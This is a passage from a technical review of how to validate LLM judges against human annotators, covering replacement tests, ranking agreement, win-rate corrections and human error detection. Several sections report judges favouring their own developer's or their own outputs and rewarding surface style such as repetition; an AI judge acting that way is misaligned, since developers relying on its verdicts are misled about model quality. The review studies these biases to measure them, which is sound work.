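This avoids the problem with the A, A, B vote, because the judge and the left-out person are scored against the same remaining votes. If the judge picks A and the person who voted B is left out, the judge matches both remaining votes and wins. If one of the A voters is left out, the judge and that person each match one of the two remaining votes, so they draw.

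Suppose a judge matches more of the other annotators than Ann does on 12 of 100 items, fewer on 18, and the same number on 70. The judge then does at least as well as Ann on 82% of items, and Ann does at least as well as the judge on 88%. With the expert margin of 0.2, the judge has to exceed 68%. It clearly does (p ≈ 0.006), so it "wins" against Ann even though she did better. With the crowdworker margin of 0.1, it has to exceed 78%, and the evidence that it does is too weak (p ≈ 0.23).

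The choice of margin often decides the result. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of margins on ten datasets and found that nearly every judge passed with margins above 0.3 and nearly every judge failed with margins below 0.05. Their suggested margins give a judge the most leeway when it replaces experts, whose labels cost the most. That makes sense for a developer trying to save money, but mistakes in expert fields can also be the most harmful. Calderon and colleagues accept other margins if researchers justify them, and they include the consequences of mistakes among the relevant reasons. A developer should choose the margin before seeing the results.

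At least one judge passed with some prompt on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, where none of the six models, given a plain prompt, beat any of the three experts at a margin of 0.2, although GPT-4o matched the majority verdict on 68% of items. The judges may not have been worse than people. Each expert had labelled only 82 items on average, and most items had just two labels, so the judge and the left-out expert usually had only one other person to match. Still, the result shows that the evidence is much weaker than the comparison of 85% with 81% suggests.

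A poor judge can also pass the test when one label is very common. In SummEval, a set of rated summaries, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source text. Mistral-v3 passed on this criterion, apparently because it gave the top score about as often as people did. Other models gave it only about 30% of the time and did much worse. Across all criteria, Mistral-v3's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's scores. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

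They also proved that, for categorical labels, a judge that always picks the majority verdict gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing judges. But that judge would be wrong on a fifth of the pairs in the set with misleading answers.

### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the judge with individual annotators, so each annotator has to label many of the same items. Preference data often doesn't meet this condition, because many people contribute only a few votes each. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that works without records of who gave which label. It requires at least three human labels per item, so it still can't be applied to datasets like Chatbot Arena, where most pairs have one vote.

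The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with replacement, and three human labels for each item. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, for this all-human panel. Then it replaces one randomly chosen label per item with the judge's and calculates alpha again. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, alpha falls by less than this margin:

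margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the human alpha is 0.6, the margin is 0.04, so agreement on the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56. The judge's own agreement with people can be somewhat lower, because one of the three pairs in a panel of three labels is still human–human. If the judge gives each label about as often as people do, its alpha with individual people can be as low as 0.54. The margin is wider when people disagree more, which allows for subjective tasks but also makes the test easier to pass on noisy data.

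Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. With 200 items and four possible labels, judges that made fewer errors than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and judges that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the better judges still passed 88% of the time. With only two possible labels, the better judges passed 82% of the time even with 200 items, so a developer with preference pairs and no tie option should plan for more than 100 items.

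They then tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some judges don't accept every medium, so this gave 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Judges passed in 71 of these (35%) with the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with each judge's best prompt. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of up to five prompts on the same data gives a judge several chances to pass by luck.

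Whether a judge passed depended heavily on the task. With the default prompt, every judge passed when rating restaurant reviews by stars, but none did when rating the persuasiveness of arguments or the severity of hate speech. On MultiPref, where the human alpha was 0.28, replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.33. Using Llama 3.1 8B's label instead lowered it to 0.12, a drop of 0.16 when the margin allows only about 0.07.

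About 100 items were often enough for a judge to pass. For each judge that passed with 300 items, Omar and colleagues found the smallest number it needed to pass. The median was 111, and only one judge needed more than 150. A judge that fails with 100 items may still pass with more.

One dataset of everyday images had known correct labels, so the test could be checked against them. People were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right. Preference pairs are a harder case because they rarely have known correct answers and people agree on them much less.

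Omar and colleagues state that the test can't detect errors the judge shares with people, since repeating a common mistake raises agreement. When they simulated a shared bias by giving each item a tempting wrong label, noisier judges still passed only 2% of the time. But the true label remained the most likely answer on every item, so the simulation doesn't cover cases where a polished wrong answer misleads most people.

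Passing also means little when people barely agree. A simulated judge that labelled at random never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but passed in 62–92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2. That threshold excludes many preference sets. MultiPref meets it, but Omar and colleagues' four sets of preferences about generated images, web pages, speech and video had alphas between 0.01 and 0.12. If two verdicts are equally common, an alpha of 0.12 means that people agree on only 56% of pairs. A developer with such data should find out why people disagree before deciding whether a judge could replace them.

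A judge can also pass on the whole pool of annotators but fail on a demographic group within it. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four judges passed overall with their best prompts. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. They failed narrowly, and running 13 tests makes it more likely that a judge will fail at least one by chance, so this is a reason to collect more labels from that group rather than proof of bias.

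### Human-like judges and unusually consistent ones

A judge that agrees with people more than people agree with each other passes both replacement tests. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) puts such judges in a separate category. In that study, 54 models graded 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Three human experts had already graded each answer in the same way.

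They began by requiring a correlation of at least 0.80 between a model's scores and the average human score, which 36 models achieved. Correlation can't detect a judge that is always too harsh, because its scores still rise and fall with the human ones. For the second step, they therefore calculated each judge's average kappa with the three experts and compared it with the experts' kappas with each other, which averaged 0.801:

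z = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

A judge counted as "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if z was above 1. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like, 4 were super-consistent and 9 had a z below −1.

The "human-like" and "super-consistent" categories are not very distinct. The standard deviation comes from only three human values and is so small that slight differences in kappa change a judge's category. Mixtral 8x22B, the most super-consistent judge, had a kappa of 0.813, while the judge closest to the human average had 0.780. Bagel 34B was super-consistent with 0.804, but GPT-4.5 was human-like with 0.806, because Han and colleagues recalculate the human figures for each judge. If they had set the limit at 1.5 standard deviations instead of 1, no judge would have been super-consistent.

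"Super-consistent" is also a confusing name, because z measures agreement with people, not whether a judge repeats its own verdicts. Han and colleagues suggest that a high z could mean either that the judge is more reliable or that it tends to oversimplify difficult cases. The model of independent errors supports the first reading, since a judge that makes fewer mistakes than a person should agree with people more than they agree with each other. With two equally common labels, a perfect judge's kappa with one person would be the square root of the human–human kappa, or about 0.89 here. That figure is only a rough guide because the scores in this study had three levels. Still, the best judge's kappa of 0.813 is much closer to an ordinary expert's than to a perfect judge's.

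A developer who needs one good label per item has no reason to reject a judge for agreeing with people more than they agree with each other. But if the labels should reflect how much people differ, a judge that always picks the majority label would hide those differences. For this purpose, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, which also fails a judge if it raises agreement by more than the margin. In their simulations, the stricter test cut the pass rate of better-than-human judges from 98% to 3%.

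## Does agreement on single pairs mean the judge ranks models correctly?

Developers usually run a judge over hundreds of pairs to find out which of two models is better, or to rank a longer list. A judge can get the order wrong despite a high agreement rate, or right despite a low one, because the result depends on which models benefit from its errors as well as on how many it makes.

### The same agreement rate, opposite winners

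Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 prompts, and people prefer X's response on 60 of them. Two judges read the 100 pairs, and each disagrees with people on 20. Judge 1 errs at random, so it reverses about the same share of each model's wins. Judge 2 errs only in Y's favour, perhaps because Y writes longer responses.

| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks X where people prefer X (60 pairs) | 60 | 48 | 40 |
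| Picks X where people prefer Y (40 pairs) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **X's win rate** | **60%** | **56%** | **40%** |
| Agreement with people | | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Judge 2 picks the wrong model, yet its kappa is slightly higher than Judge 1's. Swapping the order of the responses would not expose the problem, because Judge 2 favours Y's responses in either position. Adding more pairs would make the wrong result look more certain. On 10,000 pairs, X's win rate under Judge 2 would still be 40%, with a margin of error of only one point.

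Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a general version of this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of cases, its estimate of a model's win rate can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 80% agreement, a judge could therefore put X's true win rate of 60% anywhere from 40% to 80%. Because X is only ten points above an even split, a developer who knows nothing else about the judge needs agreement above 90% to be sure of the winner. When a developer scores two models separately, the two estimates can be off in opposite directions, so the true gap has to exceed 2(1 − r) for the developer to be sure which model is better. Models two points apart would require agreement above 99%.

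These are worst cases, but real judges do favour particular models. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. They had too little data to say whether the judges favoured these answers because they had written them.

### When errors cancel out

Judge 1 understates X's lead but picks the right winner. With more models, a judge still shrinks the gaps but keeps the order if its error rates are the same for every model and it does better than chance. The same kind of cancelling kept the ranking of MultiPref's six models unchanged when the annotator pool changed.

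*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) examines when a judge's scores are enough to determine a ranking. If the judge can give only two scores, such as pass and fail, it only needs to treat every model the same way. With three or more scores, a judge that does this can still rank models wrongly. Suppose a judge recognises good answers (3 points) but gives mediocre ones (2 points) the same single point as bad ones. A model whose answers are all mediocre should average 2 but gets 1. A model with 70% bad answers and 30% good ones correctly gets 1.6, so it ranks above the better model.

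### How well judges rank models in practice

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives the cleanest comparison between agreement on single pairs and agreement on rankings, because its judges and voters saw the same pairs. Han and Kim took 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine models and had five judges compare the same responses in both orders. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that the judge and the voters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

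| Judge | Kappa on single pairs | Tau for the ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

All the kappas are low. Han and Kim left out votes for a tie, so every tie by a judge counted as a miss, and each pair had only one voter. Two judges still ranked the models almost exactly as the voters did. Sonnet's kappa was only 0.05 below Haiku's, but Sonnet put three times as many model pairs in the wrong order. The median tau was 0.67. Before collecting the data, Han and Kim had predicted that it would be above 0.8, in line with the common belief that judges rank models well despite errors on single pairs.

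The judges differed from the voters more on some of the nine models than on others. Compared with the voters, Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's models about 10 points higher and Alibaba's 19 points lower. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's models 25 points higher, so a judge can distort a ranking without favouring its own developer. Voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 placed it fourth. The voters may have misjudged quality, but the judges' rankings would still mislead a developer who wants to predict votes.

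More verdicts did not help when a judge tended to prefer the model people liked less. Han and Kim looked at 23 model pairs on which people preferred one model by at least 60% to 40%. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably picked the human favourite on 22 pairs, while human votes needed samples of 50 or more to do so on eight of the pairs. Luna failed on 16 pairs even with the largest samples, possibly in part because Han and Kim ran it with its reasoning turned off.

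Adding a second judge from another company protected only partly against wrong rankings. Luna picked a clear winner on 14 model pairs and was right on seven. When Han and Kim accepted Luna's verdict only if it matched Haiku's, eight of the 23 comparisons had a result, and seven of those were right. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including the one they both got wrong.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) covered many more models. It had 48 judges score the responses of 63 models to 500 prompts, and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The judges were eight reward models and ten LLMs, each LLM with four kinds of prompt. The best judge reached a tau of 0.83, so it put about one model pair in twelve in the wrong order. Some reward models with 8 billion parameters did almost as well as the largest LLMs.

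Judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models. This is limited evidence that agreement on single pairs doesn't carry over to rankings, because most of RewardBench's labels are not human preferences, and Gera and colleagues also used somewhat different prompts. Their findings about individual models are more direct evidence. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often putting it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to produce worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56).

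Some judges also exaggerated the gaps between models. Where people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often did so more than 90% of the time. Random errors would instead have pulled the figure down towards 50%. Gera and colleagues suggest that the human votes may be noisier, since they come from many people with different tastes, or that judges may rely on surface features typical of strong models. Exaggeration is harmless if a developer needs only the order of the models, and it even makes the order easier to detect. But a judge's 90% win rate can't be taken as a forecast of how often users will prefer a model.

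### Why an easy mix of models flatters a judge

GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the average depends on which models are in the set. Suppose a benchmark has six models in order of quality, which makes 15 match-ups. A judge agrees with people on 70% of responses in the five match-ups between neighbours, 85% in the four between models two places apart, and 97% in the other six. Its overall agreement is 85%, but a developer checking whether a new version beats the last one is comparing neighbours, where agreement is 70%.

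High agreement is also weak evidence of a judge's quality when one model is much stronger than the other, as it is on any lopsided set. The judge could achieve it by recognising the stronger model's style and always choosing that model.

Including weak models also inflates ranking scores. A judge could rank 20 models correctly except for the order of the top five, which it guesses. Only ten of the 190 model pairs are between two top-five models, and guessing gets about half of those right. The judge's tau would be about 0.95, even though its ranking would be no help in choosing among the top five.

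*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found in controlled experiments that automatic rankings became much less accurate when the models were similar in quality, and that the judge best at picking the better response did not always produce the best ranking. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers usually validate judges under conditions quite unlike model development, where the systems being compared are close in ability. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting agreement separately for each pair of models, or at least for the closest pairs.

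### Choosing among responses to one prompt

Some developers use a judge to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt, a method called best-of-N selection. Each choice depends only on the scores for that prompt, so errors can't average out over thousands of prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this method on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100.

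Across all the responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Landesberg then measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best response − quality of random choice)

For example, if four responses have a quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect one gets 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same score has to choose at random, so its recovery is zero. GPT-5's recovery was 21%, and it picked the best response 31.6% of the time.

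Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to poor responses from every model, and both GPT-5 and the reference gave those responses low scores. That raises the correlation but doesn't help choose between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave both responses the same score in 67% of same-prompt pairs, compared with 16% for the reference.

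When GPT-5 was asked to compare two responses directly, ties on 7,000 pairs fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response. But when Landesberg had judges compare all the pairs among four responses on a strict budget, they did worse than when they scored each response separately.

The deliberately bad responses also show how an easy mix can inflate a judge's score. Adding them to the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four apart. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg describes them as proxies for true quality, so these figures don't measure how well GPT-5 matches people. But anyone who validates a judge with a single correlation over many prompts faces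 the same problem. Agreement on preference pairs avoids part of this problem, because both responses answer the same prompt.

### Correcting a judge's win rate

A developer who has human labels for a small sample of pairs can use them to correct the judge's win rate on a much larger set. One method needs only the judge's two error rates. Let u be the share of X's true wins that the judge gives to Y, and v the share of Y's true wins that it gives to X. If θ is X's true win rate, the judge reports a win rate p that combines the wins it correctly gives to X with those it wrongly takes from Y:

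p = θ(1 − u) + (1 − θ)v

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p − v) / (1 − u − v)

Judge 1 picks Y in 12 of the 60 comparisons that X won and picks X in 8 of the 40 that Y won, so its error rates on X's wins (u) and Y's wins (v) are both 0.2. Judge 2 picks Y in 20 of the 60 comparisons that X won and makes no errors on the 40 that Y won, so u is 1/3 and v is 0.

- **Judge 1:** (0.56 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%
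- **Judge 2:** (0.40 − 0) / (1 − 1/3 − 0) = 0.40 / 0.667 = 60%

Both estimates now match the human result. The agreement rate alone is not enough for this correction. A developer who knew only that Judge 2 was wrong on 20% of pairs, and assumed the errors were evenly spread, would set both error rates to 0.2 and adjust 40% to 33%, which is further from the human result.

The formula comes from a 1978 method for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's win rate and its error rates.

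Prediction-powered inference is a simpler correction. The developer works out how far the judge's win rate is from the human one on the labelled sample, then adds that difference to the judge's win rate on the larger set:

θ = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

The corrected estimate is 0.56 + (0.60 − 0.56) = 60% for Judge 1 and 0.40 + (0.60 − 0.40) = 60% for Judge 2. PPI++, a refined version of this method, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

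All these methods give the right answer on average, but their precision differs. Suppose the developer has human labels on 200 random pairs and the judge's verdicts on 10,000 others. The standard variance formulas give these 95% margins:

| Method | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels, no judge | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Correction from two error rates | ±9.4 points | ±7.7 points |
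| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.2 points | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points | ±5.1 points |

Judge 2, which picked the wrong model, gives the more precise estimate once corrected, because its errors are more predictable. Correcting with error rates is less precise here than using the 200 human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate u and v and discards their direct evidence about X's win rate. Lee and colleagues worked out that, when both error rates are the same, this correction beats human labels alone only if the judge is right on more than about 85% of pairs. None of the seven judges they assessed this way, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

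Correction can also make a ranking worse if there are too few human labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six older models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 100 random splits of the data into a labelled sample and a test set. They counted how often the result matched the human ranking exactly:

| Judge | Labelled share of the data | Raw win rates | Corrected win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
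| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The raw win rates from GPT-4.1 already gave nearly the right ranking. Correcting them with error rates estimated from a small labelled sample added more noise than the bias it removed, but the correction helped when the labelled sample was larger.

### Each model needs its own labels

A judge's error rates can be estimated once and reused for new models only if they stay the same across models. A judge that prefers one model's style breaks that condition. Lee and colleagues proved that if the error rates do stay the same, using them to correct the judge's results works even when the labelled sample has a different share of wins from the test set, which prediction-powered inference can't handle.

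Fiedler tested what happens when it fails, using the biology answers that Mistral Large judged much less reliably for Gemma 3 12B than for Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates shared by both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
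| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion much worse, and its interval still excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead so much that its interval missed the true value. On mathematics, the judge was better and its error rates differed less between models. There, the intervals from the two methods with separate labels for each model contained the true difference, while the raw scores and the shared correction still produced a false winner. Fiedler therefore prefers PPI++ with labels for each model, and advises weaker claims whenever the judge is poor or its error rates vary.

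*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two error rates into the estimate from the start and can let them differ between types of output. It can adapt to a judge that is good on some material and bad on the rest, but the developer still has to know the error rates at least roughly.

Fiedler's recommendations for reporting a result from an LLM judge include:

- whether the figure is raw or corrected, and by which method
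- how many labelled responses the correction used, and whether they came from every model in the comparison
- the judge's error rates for each model, and the difference between models, with intervals
- an interval for the final result, with a statement of which sources of uncertainty it covers

### How many human labels can a correction save?

Corrections are worthwhile if they let developers buy fewer human labels. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on the saving. However many verdicts the judge provides, a correction can make the human labels worth at most this many times their number:

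1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For Judge 1, ρ² is 0.35, so combining 200 human labels with the judge's verdicts gives at most the precision of about 308 human labels alone. For Judge 2, ρ² is 0.44, and the maximum is 360.

Their main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, ρ² is at most 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so a correction can at best halve the number of human labels a developer needs. For example, suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time, and a judge marks right and wrong answers correctly 85% of the time. The judge makes more mistakes than the model, so most of the answers it rejects are right. Here ρ² is 0.26, and 200 human labels are worth at most about 269.

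The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Both the true score and the judge's verdict have two values, such as right and wrong. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference only.
- The human-labelled cases are a random sample, and the developer wants an estimate that is right on average without modelling how scores depend on the prompt.
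- The judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds.

The last assumption fits a judge marking a newer, stronger model on questions with right answers. It doesn't fit the example of X and Y, where the judges agree with people on 80% of pairs and X wins only 60%. For the same reason, the theorem won't cover most judges when two models are closely matched. The formula with ρ still applies, but it limits the savings. If two models are evenly matched and the judge's errors are random, agreement has to exceed about 85% before a correction can more than halve the number of labels needed.

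A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge passes a random 90% of its answers, the judge agrees with the true scores on 82% of answers and reports the correct average. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so the developer would need as many human labels as without the judge.

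In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving in human labels was usually smaller than the limit. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of the human labels for some models but never fully doubled it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the value more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts increased the gain somewhat.

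Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, the limit rises to 20. A developer who can give the judge a reference solution, or train it for one narrow task, may therefore save far more than half the human labels, even when assessing the strongest models.

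## Does agreement with preferences show that the judge recognises quality?

A high agreement rate is direct evidence that a judge predicts people's choices on pairs like those in the gold set. Developers often take it as evidence that the judge can tell good responses from bad ones. That broader conclusion also needs the following to be true:

- People choose mainly by quality and notice when a response is wrong.
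- The judge does as well on the pairs that matter most as it does on average.
- Its agreement with people carries over to other models, questions and languages, and to responses from models trained to please it.

### People miss errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that people's overall ratings depend only weakly on whether a text is true. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and another group marked the same texts for ten types of error. Six of the types lowered the overall rating. Refusals to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much less effect.

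The raters may not have cared about the errors, or they may not have noticed them. A second experiment suggests that people often don't notice. The researchers used hidden instructions to make five models write confidently or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, with instructions to look facts up, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 responses themselves. These are the shares of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

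| Tone of the responses | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the confident responses, where the researchers found the most. Even if every reported error was real, the crowdworkers caught only about one in eleven of the errors in the confident responses, compared with more than half in the cautious ones.

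The true error rates are uncertain because the researchers knew what they were testing and, judging by their percentages, checked only about 50 to 60 responses for each tone. Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported similar error rates for simple and complex responses (5.1% and 4.4%), although the researchers found more errors in the simple ones (25.0% against 18.6%). Ratings of confidence and quality were correlated (0.68), but this could be partly because good responses sound more confident.

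More recent studies with different designs also find that people miss errors and respond to presentation. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked summaries that people had already labelled. A language model suggested possible errors, and annotators accepted or rejected them. Of 500 summaries labelled "consistent", 128 contained factual inconsistencies. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with a human's and an AI's annotations of individual sentences. When asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% chose the human's, a difference the researchers attribute to style and structure. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators' attitudes to AI affected how they marked its suggestions, even though the task had objectively correct answers.

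If a judge overlooks the same errors as the crowdworkers, it will agree with them more often than a judge that catches those errors.

### Judges are weak on questions they can't answer

Judges also have difficulty assessing correctness. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) tested whether judges can recognise a correct answer when style is irrelevant. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear consensus.

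They then made 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and had five of the models pick the correct one. Because the judges had also answered the questions themselves, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa with the annotators for four of the judges, which had no reference answer, their own answer or a human-written one:

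| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own answer | Right: human reference | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own answer | Wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

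Without a reference, every judge was much worse at judging answers to questions it had itself answered wrongly, and Phi 4 did no better than chance on them. Giving a judge its own wrong answer as a reference usually made its judgments even worse. A human reference restored most of the lost agreement.

Whether a reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. In a further comparison on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa across the judges was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. A developer can therefore have a model draft the references and pay people only to check them. The check is essential because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning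 questions were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Newer judges can answer many more questions than these, so their weaknesses will be on harder questions. The agreement rate therefore depends on the share of such questions in the gold set, as it does on the share of close pairs.

### Preferences can still rank models by accuracy

A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank models in nearly the right order. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026) compared model rankings based on pairwise verdicts with rankings based on accuracy. The verdicts came from language models, not people, and the prompt asked the judge to pick the answer it was more confident was correct. The study therefore tests judges' opinions about correctness and provides little evidence about whether human preferences track it.

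They took five benchmarks with known answers and removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, so that the models had to write out their answers. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared pairs of answers without seeing the answer key. To turn its verdicts into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength θᵢ such that:

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

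They then counted how many pairs of models were in a different order from the accuracy ranking:

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 6% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 20% |

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was the hardest for the judge, which answered only 4.9% of them correctly. It still ordered 80% of the model pairs correctly when it compared the models' answers. When it instead marked each answer as correct or incorrect, its marks put 38.2% of the pairs in the wrong order. Comparing answers also worked better than marking them for two of the other three weak judges.

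These results are compatible with those of Krumdick and colleagues, because errors that don't favour any particular model largely cancel out in a ranking. A developer could use such a judge to rank models but shouldn't rely on its verdict on a single answer.

The mix of models also made the task easier. Remeli and Hardt chose from models ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, though they report that this filter had little effect.

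The judge didn't rely only on correctness. In almost 58% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet those pairs alone still gave a fairly accurate ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.68 compared with 0.80 for all pairs. One reason was that less accurate models more often failed to stop after their final answer and repeated themselves, which the researchers call echo.

To test whether echo affected the verdicts, they added repetition to answers from BIG-Bench Hard and had OpenAI's o3 judge them. When both answers were right or both wrong, o3 originally chose answer A 65% of the time. This share fell to 29% when they added repetition to A and rose to 81% when they added it to B. When only one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect.

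Repetition is a useful clue to quality only as long as weaker models repeat themselves more than stronger ones. If a developer fixed a model's repetition, the model would win more comparisons without becoming more accurate.

### An average can hide the cases that matter

Developers sometimes validate a panel of judges on a whole dataset and then use it to settle one kind of case. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Breaking the Mirror*, a study of self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. The reference verdict was the majority choice of Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers counted a case as bias if Llama chose its own summary and the panel chose GPT-3.5's.

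They also checked 283 of the panel's verdicts by hand:

| Type of case | Human agreement with the panel |
|---|---|
| Llama and the panel both chose GPT-3.5's summary | 90.5% |
| Llama and the panel both chose Llama's summary | 84.7% |
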